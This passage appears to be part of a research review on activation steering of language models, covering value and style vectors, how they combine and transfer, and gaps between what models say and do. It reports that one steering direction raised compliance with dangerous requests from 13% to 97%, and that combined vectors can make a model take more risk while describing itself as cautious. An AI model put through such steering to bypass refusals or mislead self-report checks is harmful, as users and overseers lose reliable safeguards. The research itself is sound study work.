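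Methods based on activation differences scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 on Llama. The optimised vectors scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where steering towards a value tended to help its opposites more than its neighbours. These scores average over 20 or 40 pairs of values at each distance, which makes them steadier than the result for any single pair. Each value has only 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by five percentage points, and a developer couldn't safely use a single result to judge how steering towards caring affects tradition.

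Abootorabi and colleagues say that steering lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. But they removed the averages first, so a "suppressed" value may not have fallen. If steering towards achievement raised dominance by 12 points, caring by 4 and all the other values by 8 on average, this analysis would count caring as suppressed even though the model had become more caring. Such a general rise is plausible because the steering vectors still contained the common part that the researchers had subtracted for the comparison with the circle.

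They argue that matching the circle predicts these side effects better than steering well on the target value does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, their main measure of how orderly the side effects were had a correlation of 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with performance on the target. With so few combinations, a gap of 0.06 is weak evidence, but the gap was 0.18 on a second measure that used groups of values instead of distances.

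Some values do oppose each other when a model is given several targets at once. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set targets for two Schwartz values, each at one of four intensities, and found that models given opposed values tended to favour one over the other. With five targets, conformity could fall despite its own positive target if the target for universalism was strongly positive. Even a method with perfectly separate controls would face some of this conflict, because an answer about whether to obey an unjust rule can't fully satisfy both conformity and universalism.

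### Twenty-one workplace values

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, studied values that are not arranged in a circle. They used a list of 21 workplace values, including innovation, confidentiality, integrity and accountability, and a set of workplace dilemmas labelled with the values each one involves. An answer passed only if a judge model found that it complied with every labelled value. Unsteered models complied with about 87% of the individual values but passed only 61% to 64% of the dilemmas. Each dilemma has about four values, so if failures were independent, 87% compliance on each value would give a pass rate of only a little over half. General alignment is harder than alignment with any single value because an answer that fails on one value fails overall.

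The researchers first had the model write two answers to every dilemma, one upholding all the relevant values and one violating them all. They built each value's vector by averaging the differences between the two answers over the dilemmas involving that value. The 21 vectors were almost the same, with an average cosine with one another of 0.94 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 on Mistral-7B and 0.94 on Phi-3.5-mini. Each was also close to the overall difference between complying and violating.

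To see how little variety that leaves, one can use the effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors really spans. For n vectors of length 1 that all have a cosine of c with one another, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)c²)

For 21 vectors at right angles this gives 21, and for 21 vectors with a cosine of 0.94 it gives 1.1. Mittal and colleagues measured between 1.1 and 1.2 on the three models. (Twenty vectors in a perfect Schwartz circle, whose cosines vary, would have an effective rank of exactly 2.)

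Much of this similarity comes from the data, because a dilemma that involves both innovation and confidentiality contributes the same pair of answers to both vectors. But Mittal and colleagues also had a model write separate dilemmas for each value, and the resulting vectors still lined up with the general difference between complying and violating. This is consistent with the circle that Abootorabi and colleagues found, because they subtracted the common part before measuring anything, while Mittal and colleagues left it in. A set of vectors can share a large general component and still have smaller differences that follow a pattern.

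Mittal and colleagues tried to isolate each value by changing the contrast pairs. In each pair, one answer came from a prompt listing all the relevant values, and the other came from the same prompt with one value left out. They kept a pair only if the judge found that the first answer complied with the omitted value, the second did not, and both complied with at least half of the other values. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 on Qwen, 0.10 on Mistral and 0.45 on Phi.

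Some of this separation may be noise, because the filter left just 384 pairs for Qwen, about 18 per value, and 753 and 803 for the other two models. Braun found that most traits needed around 150 pairs for a stable vector. Random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so they can make vectors look distinct. If half of each vector's squared length were noise, a true cosine of 0.9 would appear as 0.45. A true overlap of 0.45 would solve the problem, since it would reduce length by only 12%. Building two vectors for the same value from separate halves of its pairs, and checking that they agree, would show how much of the separation is real.

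The effect on compliance was modest without a prompt and larger with one. In the table, "prompt" means instructions that name the values relevant to the dilemma.

| Dilemmas in which the model complied with every value | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Steered, ordinary contrasts | 60.4% | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Steered, one value isolated at a time | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
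| Prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Prompt and ordinary steering | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Prompt and value-isolating steering | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The combination beat the prompt alone on every model, but the difference was statistically significant only on Phi, where it was 12 points. On Phi, adding the vector helped at layer 16 but not at layer 27. The table uses the strengths that gave the highest compliance in a search, which makes steering look slightly better than it is. A second judge from another model family passed far fewer answers, including only about 45% of the unsteered ones, but the same main differences were significant under both judges.

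The value-isolating results in the table use one vector for every dilemma, the average over all the retained pairs, so none of these gains came from setting values separately. Mittal and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which combined only the vectors for the values relevant to each dilemma. If the vectors were independent controls, selecting the right ones should have helped. Compared with an untargeted version with the same weighting, the targeted version scored 2 points higher on Mistral, but 1.7 lower on Qwen and 1 lower on Phi.

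Mittal and colleagues then tested independence by steering towards individual values and dividing the average change in the target value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio well above 1 would indicate separate control. They got −0.53 on Qwen, −0.14 on Mistral and 0.45 on Phi, so the target value went down on average on two of the three models. They conclude that less overlap between vectors doesn't by itself give independent control over values. The ratio is somewhat biased against steering, because random ups and downs cancel in the average change for the target but not in the average size of the other changes. With 16 dilemmas per value, this could push a ratio below 1, but it doesn't explain why a vector would fail to raise its own target.

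Leakage between targets occurs even when there are only two. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along the two axes of a well-known map of national cultures and measures how much steering on one axis affects the other. It combines vectors with prompts to make the control more specific.

### When strength and addition misbehave

Cosines describe the vectors before they enter the model, so they are a guide to behaviour only if later layers treat directions in a regular way. Hewitt built vectors to show that later layers need not do this. He challenges two ideas that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024: that a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector means more of the concept or more confidence that it is present.

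One of his vectors steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, and one of those tasks is writing with a negative tone. This contradicts the idea that lengthening a vector gives more of the same behaviour. He also has pairs of vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which contradicts the idea that adding two vectors combines their behaviours.

A few simple parts are enough to produce both effects. Suppose a later layer computes

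max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

where x is the strength of the push. The result is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and is 0 again from 3 upwards, so whatever it triggers happens only within a band of strengths. Four such bands could trigger four tasks. Similarly, max(0, x + y − 1.5) is zero when either of two vectors is present at a strength of 1, and positive when both are. Transformers contain many thousands of units that apply thresholds of roughly this kind, and Hewitt's training procedure had only to find directions that exploit them.

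This is also why the result is less worrying for weak steering. For small strengths α and β, the combined effect of two vectors on any smooth output is approximately the sum of their separate effects, plus terms in α², β² and αβ. Halving both strengths halves the separate effects but cuts the extra terms to a quarter, so addition is most reliable when the steering effects are small. However, some of the most successful steering, such as Herbster and colleagues' steering for honesty, used large strengths.

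Hewitt's vectors could be called unnatural because he used gradient descent to make them behave strangely, whereas the usual method averages a model's own activations on examples of a trait. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural. He argues that the mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself odd, and that trained vectors steer better with less damage to quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that someone might succeed.

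His reply refutes the version of the linear hypothesis that says any direction which steers a model must stand for one concept, because a single counterexample is enough, however he found it. The burden of proof is also rightly on the person who wants to trust a vector. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives further reason for caution. He tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and checked whether each steering vector, once broken down into sparse autoencoder features, contained the feature for its concept. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. That could mean that the vectors don't represent the concepts, or that the features poorly capture what the model represents, and Hewitt would be wary of trusting either.

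The reply is weaker as a claim about ordinary steering. Even if trained vectors steered better, that would have no bearing on whether they are natural, and they don't always steer better. In the tests by Abootorabi and colleagues, the difference of means beat all three optimised methods on both models. Those tests also suggest the kind of definition that Hewitt asks for. One could call a set of vectors natural to the extent that the angles between them predict how steering towards one value changes the others. Vectors made from activation differences meet this definition moderately well, with no training towards the circle, while optimised vectors mostly don't meet it. The definition therefore separates the usual vectors from the kind that Hewitt built, but it is a matter of degree and applies to averages over many pairs, so it can't guarantee that a particular sum is safe.

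Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly but rejects relying on it. He advises testing each intervention thoroughly, which is sound for one or two vectors but hard to do for a whole set of values. Twenty values at three strengths each give 1,710 settings for pairs alone, and about 3.5 billion for all 20 at once. A developer could test only a tiny fraction of them and would have to predict the rest, using the regularities that Hewitt advises against relying on.

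## Whether a vector works on other tasks and alongside other vectors

Developers who rely on steering will have to use vectors in situations they haven't tested, including new kinds of task and new combinations of traits. Subbiah and colleagues studied both, using their vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested the vectors on short everyday questions like those used to create them, then on summaries and emails, and they also tested combinations of vectors.

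### Styles that steer well and badly

On the short questions, six styles were among the ten easiest to steer on both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten hardest on both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the style. A few styles worked on only one model, such as emojis on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama.

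Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that run through the whole text and are close to how models usually write. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the ends of lines, but a fixed vector pushes every word equally. But steering worked well for capitals used for emphasis, which affect only a few words, and badly for third-person narration, which runs through the whole text. The explanation also comes from the same 36 styles that it explains, so it needs a test on new ones.

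Some of the difficulty may come from how researchers make the vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors taken from activation differences with vectors trained on 400 example instructions per behaviour, across nine behaviours and 18 models. The trained vectors scored 0.68 overall and the best untrained ones scored 0.17, on a scale where the unsteered model scores 0 for a trait. If a vector taken from activation differences fails to produce a style, a trained fixed vector may therefore still produce it.

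### From short questions to summaries and emails

To test transfer, Subbiah and colleagues applied the vectors they had built and tuned on the short questions while the models wrote 125 summaries (of news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and film reviews) and 100 emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly on both models. But tweet style, which was among the hardest styles on the short questions, became much stronger in the new task.

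The researchers suggest that adding a style to a summary is less natural for a model because summaries are usually impersonal. Tweet style may have scored higher because summaries are already short. The comparison uses the steered text's scores rather than the increase from steering, so it can't separate the vector's effect from the task's. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. If GPT-4o is stricter, its lower scores would look like a failure to transfer.

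A vector may also need a different strength in a new setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested four models and found that when they worked as agents instead of chatting, the same vector needed a higher strength on one and a lower strength on the other three.

Another possibility is that some tasks are hard to steer whichever task the vector was built on. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) used a design that can show this in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint pointing to a wrong answer, and steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They built a vector on each of three question sets and tested each vector on all three sets. They did the same with four kinds of hint.

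Nguyen and colleagues could reliably steer only one of their three models, Gemma 3 12B. Steering that model raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one question set, 10 on another and 6 on the third. Vectors built from a different question set worked about as well as vectors built from the one being tested, so the effect depended mainly on which question set the vector was tested on. If writing styles behave the same way, building vectors from summaries wouldn't make summaries easier to steer. Subbiah and colleagues built all their vectors from short questions, so their results don't show whether this is true.

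Vectors have transferred successfully in other cases, including the honesty vector that Herbster and colleagues moved to four very different settings. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports a smaller success, in which a vector trained on mathematics raised by 1.5 to 3 points the share of coding problems that four small models solved within eight attempts.

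### The same task in different words

Rewording a request weakens a vector's effect much less than changing the task does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors, the kind that Todd and colleagues used to make a model give a word's opposite. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates for each of 12 tasks. The templates for opposites included "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". The vector for each template was the model's average activation with 15 worked examples minus its average activation with none. Nadaf then tried each vector on the other seven templates for the same task. Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this made 4,032 combinations of model, task and template pair.

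On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for opposites produced the right answer 74% of the time on both their own template and the others. On other templates, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% for past tenses and from 83% to 66% for translation into Spanish, the largest drop. Vectors transferred between conversational and code-like templates as well as between templates of the same style.

Nadaf's test conditions were favourable. Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, so settings that no longer suit the prompt are not a problem. The answers were only a few words long, and the task never changed.

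He also found that steering worked best on tasks the model could already do. Depending on the model, accuracy under steering had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with accuracy without steering or examples. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and don't teach new ones. That is plausible and agrees with Bas and Novak's finding that steering can't supply knowledge of a particular public figure. But the correlation is weak evidence for it, because even if steering did nothing, the two accuracies would be identical and the correlation would be 1. Steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, and a better test would be whether those gains were larger on tasks the model could already partly do.

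*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a test to predict which vectors will work. The test is based on the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into word probabilities, as if it came from the last layer. On five models, the test's ranking of concepts by how well they could be steered correlated with the actual ranking at 0.86 to 0.91.

Nadaf's results are less encouraging for this approach, because on his tasks a failure of the logit lens gave almost no indication of whether steering would fail. He counted either method as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Steering succeeded in 58 of the 61 combinations of task and model where the lens succeeded, and in 10 of the 11 where it failed.

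### Broad skills and five behaviours at once

An earlier study suggests that a broad skill is not always harder to remove than a narrow one. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to weaken Llama 2's ability to predict computer code, either in general or only in Python, by adding a vector for ordinary text and subtracting one for code. At layer 15, when correct predictions fell by 10% on code, they fell by only 3% on ordinary text, but a 40% drop on code came with a 20% drop on ordinary text. The results for Python were similar, although the researchers had expected the narrower skill to be easier to remove cleanly.

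However, the experiment compared Python only with ordinary text, so the Python vector may have damaged coding in general, not just in Python. Weakening a skill is also easier than producing good behaviour, because many kinds of disturbance make a model worse.

Van der Weij and colleagues then tried to steer five behaviours together: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Each vector except the one for sycophancy worked on two-option questions when used alone. When they summed or averaged all five vectors into one, only short-sightedness still moved substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration, the reverse of what they wanted.

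Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. The vectors for short-sightedness and wealth-seeking had about as strong an effect as they had alone, while those for agreeableness and opposition to immigration had weak and erratic effects. At moderate strength, general next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. But the model only had to choose between two answers, so this test couldn't show whether adding five vectors at once would garble longer text.

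### Four ways to combine style vectors

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering on longer text. For two styles, v₁ and v₂ are the steering vectors, α₁ and α₂ are their separately tuned strengths, and u₁ and u₂ are the same vectors scaled to length 1.

Orthogonalising removes from v₂ the part that points along v₁, then adds both:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂(v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁)

This deals with the kind of overlap found among value vectors. The separate-layers method adds each vector at the layer where it works best alone, and moves the second vector down a layer if the two coincide. The tuned mean averages the two pushes:

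h′ = h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2

The unit-length method ignores the separate strengths. It averages n vectors of length 1 and multiplies the result by one shared strength:

h′ = h + α(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The researchers set this α at about twice the average length of the steering vectors at the chosen layer. When two styles had different best layers, orthogonalising and the tuned mean were both the same as the separate-layers method, so the three methods' results partly overlap.

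They tested pairs of styles on the short questions to separate the effect of combining vectors from that of a new task. The table compares the two styles' average score when steered together with their average when each was steered alone, which was about 76 out of 100 on Qwen and 72 on Llama.

| Method | Qwen: change in style score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in style score | Llama: coherence |
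|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points. On Llama, orthogonalising preserved the styles best, but its average coherence was 56, below the cut-off of 75 that Subbiah and colleagues used for single vectors. Only the unit-length method stayed above that cut-off. At layer 20 on Qwen, the unit-length method also preserved the styles best, so coherence and style don't always trade off. One style in the pair still scored about 13 points higher than the other, and the same was true on Llama.

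### From two vectors to four

Subbiah and colleagues tested larger combinations on the summaries and emails. Style scores fell with each added vector under every method. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2, meaning the judge found no overall sign of the requested styles. Only the unit-length method kept the text coherent. The best balance of style and coherence came from the unit-length method at layer 20 on Qwen and from the tuned mean on Llama.

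Part of this loss follows from the averaging. In the unit-length method, each vector has strength α/n, which is half of α with two vectors and a quarter with four. If the vectors are at right angles, their sum has length α/√n, which is 0.71α for two vectors and 0.5α for four. Adding styles therefore steers the model less, which would explain why Subbiah and colleagues found that coherence rose. They suggest increasing α with the number of vectors. Doubling it for four vectors would give each the same strength as in a pair, but would make the sum 1.4 times as long as the pair's and probably reduce coherence somewhat.

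Averaging can't explain the failure of the separate-layers method, which keeps every vector at full strength. Under that method, the text itself broke down.

The study covers only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work better with several vectors. It also relied entirely on automated judges to score the text. Styles are an imperfect substitute for values because rhyme and screenplays require particular forms of text. Trouble with these styles is therefore weak evidence about honesty or fairness.

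### Why sums fail, and what joint training changes

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) identifies two problems with adding vectors. First, the vectors can differ in length. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the longest personality vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it dominated the sum, and the dominant trait changed from layer to layer. Second, the vectors can be partly opposed. Those for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45, so each partly cancelled the other.

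Their alternative rotates the part of an activation that lies in the space spanned by the trait directions, turning it towards the traits for which the current token has negative readings. For example, if an activation has readings of −3 and −4 along two perpendicular trait directions, the rotation changes them to 3 and 4. The rotated part keeps its length of 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. An optional extra push helps when the original readings are weak.

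Ghasemi and colleagues scored success by the geometric mean of the improvements in each trait on a ten-point scale, and made the score negative if any trait failed to improve. For conversational tones on Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary addition scored 2.54 with one tone, 0.26 with two and −0.07 with three. Rotation scored higher, at 2.94, 0.92 and 0.24, but most of the gain still disappeared by the third tone.

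Rotation did less well in tests by Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, 2026). They asked nine models to write in one of nine languages while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as formality, humour or truthfulness. They gave each method a combined score from 0 to 100 for language, behaviour and, usually, relevance to the question. Rotation averaged 48.2, slightly below the 49.6 for fixed vectors.

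Gurgurov and colleagues got much better results from contextual steering, which calculates each vector's strength from the current activation. It scored 64.8 when they trained the strengths for each trait separately and 82.5 when they trained them together, compared with 72.4 for prompting. With three traits, joint training still scored at least 80 on every model.

The steering directions were nearly at right angles, so overlap between them doesn't explain why fixed vectors failed. Each vector changes the activations that the other vectors act on, and training the strengths separately doesn't expose them to those changes. Joint training lets the strengths adjust to each other. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the share of positions where two strengths had the same sign from 71% to 39%.

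Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that vectors combine more reliably when the angle between them is closer to a right angle. They tested fixed vectors on four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The vectors for language and conciseness were nearly at right angles, but combining them generally worked less well than a prompt. A near-right angle may help, but it doesn't guarantee that two fixed vectors will work together.

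Steering still weakens other abilities when traits are trained jointly. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with two jointly trained traits and 61.2% with three. Fixed vectors lowered it to 41.6% with two traits and 39.2% with three. Every combination included an output language, which rarely conflicts with a tone or behaviour, so these traits were easier to combine than two opposed values would be.

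The method also makes steering less flexible, because a developer needs example answers that show all the chosen traits at once and must retrain the strengths for each new combination.

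## Whether steering changes what a model does or only what it says

Most studies of value steering score what a model writes. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for example, scored advice. These studies measure reported values, which a model expresses when it fills in a questionnaire, takes a position or advises someone. Its enacted values are those its choices reflect when it carries out a task. Alignment is mainly about enacted values, since a model that recommends caution and then gambles a client's savings is misaligned.

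For some targets, there is little difference between what a model says and what it does. A formal tone exists only in text, and a model lies with words, so Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector changed behavior when it reduced deception in the game Among Us. But a model can claim to be cautious or fair, or to dislike power, and still act otherwise.

Even without steering, models' statements and choices often disagree. In one example from Shen, Clark and Mitra's *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value in a scenario about health in Nigeria, then chose the action that expressed it. Questionnaires written for humans may suit language models badly, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar gap using 300 new items about habits such as refusing too often. In *Rethinking Psychometric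 Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that stated intentions predicted behaviour moderately well within one conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of their four tasks. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, stated intentions no longer predicted sycophancy.

A questionnaire and a task give the model different text, which alone might explain the gap between what it says and what it does. Steering allows a cleaner test, because researchers can add the same vector in both settings and see which outputs change.

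### Nine vectors for one disposition

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. They measured behaviour with two gambling-style tasks. In the card task, the prompt gives the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards, and the model answers with how many cards it would turn over. Each safe card earns points, but a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and a burst wipes out the winnings. The model answers in advance with how many times it would pump.

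One of the two questionnaires has 44 statements about personality, none of which mention risk. The researchers scored the answers against the typical profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be more outgoing and open to experience, and less anxious, agreeable and conscientious. The other questionnaire asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things.

They built steering vectors in nine ways, using four kinds of material. For each vector, they measured the difference between steering towards risk and steering away from it. They divided this difference by the standard deviation of the same measure for random vectors, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects.

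| Material for the vector | Example | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Rounds where it would turn many cards, against rounds where it would turn few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3 methods) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
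| Personality profiles (2 methods) | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from descriptions and personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 cases, each combining one method, one model and one questionnaire. They changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding cases, so a developer who checked them only with a questionnaire would wrongly conclude that they worked.

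Even at up to eight times the main steering strength, the average effect of these vectors on behaviour stayed between 0 and 1.3 units. A few individual cases passed the threshold at higher strengths, but some moved in the wrong direction, with Qwen becoming more cautious at cards.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same descriptions as prompts. The prompts still affected self-reports far more than behaviour, which accounted for a median of about 15% of the combined effect. But they did change behaviour somewhat, while the vectors built from the same descriptions barely did. Even at its greatest strength, the thrill-seeking vector affected behaviour less than a tenth as much as its description did as a prompt.

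The methods also differed in where the researchers took the activations. For instructions and choices, they used the point in the task where the model decides, but for most descriptions they used unrelated text. This could favour instructions and choices in tests of behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that the methods ranked in a broadly similar order with prompts, which don't require choosing where to take activations.

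### What the behaviour vectors captured

Vectors built from the model's own choices on one task changed its behaviour in all 16 cases but kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. One vector built from balloon choices shifted the log-odds of a risky answer by 1.63 on the balloon task but by only 0.03 on the card task, whereas a vector for a general appetite for risk should have shifted both.

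These vectors may capture how favourable a round looks rather than an appetite for risk. The card rounds differ in their stakes and in how many loss cards they contain, so the rounds where a model would turn many cards are probably the ones with better odds. Steering with a vector built from this contrast could make the model overestimate its odds in every round and so turn more cards, with no change in its appetite for risk.

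Vectors from task instructions seemed to do better, changing behaviour in 11 of 16 cases and self-reports in 24 of 32. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also contains the idea of a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for surface cues such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted the part of each steering vector that lay along them. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%) and did not pass the threshold at any strength. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

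Quantity may be more than a surface cue here. In both tasks, taking more risk means giving a larger number, so the subtraction may also have removed part of the intended behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. A task where the bolder choice was sometimes the smaller number would separate risk-taking from quantity.

### Making words and actions agree or conflict

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports, so a developer can combine one of each. Let B be a behaviour vector and S a self-report vector, both of length 1. The combination is

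v = (1 − β)B + sβS

scaled back to length 1, where β sets the share of the self-report vector and s is either +1 or −1. If B and S are at right angles and β is 0.5, the scaled vector contains 0.71 of each. With s at +1, it pushes both behaviour and self-report towards risk. With s at −1, it pushes the model to take more risk while describing itself as more cautious. Subtracting that vector instead of adding it should produce a cautious model that describes itself as bold.

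Kocielnik and colleagues used vectors from the model's own choices for B, and vectors from descriptions or personality traits for S. With s at +1, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s at −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, ranging from 69% to 89% across the four models. These figures reflect only the direction of each change, so a very small shift counts as much as a large one. It was harder to move the two in opposite directions when the behaviour vector alone already moved self-reports the same way as behaviour.

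Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it sound safer on a questionnaire while it takes more risks. Steering is less useful for keeping a model's words and actions in agreement. The behaviour vectors hardly worked outside the task they came from, so a developer would probably need a new one for each task.

### Values expressed with and without a request

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* examines whether a model uses the same internal mechanism to express a value unprompted as it does on request. The researchers collected 26,334 questions from real users that touched on the ten original Schwartz values. For each value, they built one vector by contrasting answers written without any instruction that expressed the value with those that didn't, and another from answers written under an instruction to prioritise the value.

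The unprompted and prompted vectors partly overlapped. On an English questionnaire with a six-point scale, the unprompted vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for the target value by an average of 1.86 points, and the prompted vectors by 2.44. When the researchers removed the part that the two kinds of vectors shared, the gains fell to 0.23 and 1.31 points, respectively. Most of the unprompted vectors' effect on this test therefore depended on the shared part, while the prompted vectors kept more than half of their effect without it.

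Some of that extra effect came from greater obedience. The differences between the prompted and unprompted vectors pointed in similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along the average difference made models follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. When system prompts instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer dangerous requests, adding this direction raised the success rate on one benchmark from 13% to 97%. Many steering vectors, including persona vectors, come from answers that a model wrote under instruction, so they may also make models more compliant.

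A model can volunteer a value in conversation and still not act on it. The study includes one brief test that comes closer to measuring how a model acts, using MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model chooses its character's actions. Vectors for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and vectors for benevolence reduced both. So a value vector built from written answers can affect a model's choices, at least in fiction.

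### Other tests of conduct

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports mixed results on Qwen2.5-7B with vectors built from written answers to moral dilemmas. In a game where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to $55, a much clearer effect on behaviour than descriptions of a risk-taker had. One reason may be that the dilemmas covered subjects such as charitable giving, which is close to what the game tests.

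The forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving in every game but act less forgiving in several. In a game about trusting a partner who had betrayed it, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. A judge model rated such answers as highly forgiving. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and focus on what it might gain by investing.

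For risk-taking itself, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, report broader effects than Kocielnik and colleagues did. They asked Gemma 2 9B to choose between 3,000 pairs of gambles and built a vector from the preferences shown in those choices. The vector changed the model's choices on new gambles and its ratings of how risky real-world acts are, such as forging a signature. However, they chose the best layer separately for each test, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. Rating an act as risky is also different from describing oneself as a risk-taker. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same layers for both measurements, so theirs is the stricter test of whether one intervention changes both.

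Steering can also change what a model does over several steps. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a 35-billion-parameter model on 50 short tasks in which it could run code, search the web, edit files or ask the user for help. A vector for autonomy cut requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. But all five of Yap's trait vectors mainly affected whether the model acted or asked the user. The risk vector made the model ask less without making it do more, even though the classifier behind it was as accurate as the one for eagerness to use tools, whose vector worked.

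Steering's effects on actions can transfer better than the gambling tasks suggest. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a direction for calling tools stayed effective on new tasks and interfaces. But calling a tool is a single type of action, while a value has to produce different actions in different situations.

### How far the risk-taking result reaches

Kocielnik and colleagues studied only risk-taking, which may be an unusually difficult case. They cite a large study of people in which questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, but gambling-style tasks agreed only weakly with one another or with the questionnaires. If people's answers are also poor predictors of how they play these games, a similar gap in a model is less surprising and may not be good evidence of a gap for fairness or benevolence.

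The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers took every result from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers to a single question. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the probabilities may not match what a model would write. On the balloon task, only 4% of the probability fell on valid answers, because the models rarely answered with a bare number. The card task showed the same broad pattern, with 98% of the probability on valid answers. Neither task shows what a steered model would do over a long assignment, where it can see the consequences of one decision before making the next.

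Even so, the result is reason enough for researchers to test whether a vector that raises a model's score for benevolence also makes it act more benevolently, rather than assume that it does.

### What a study of values would have to measure

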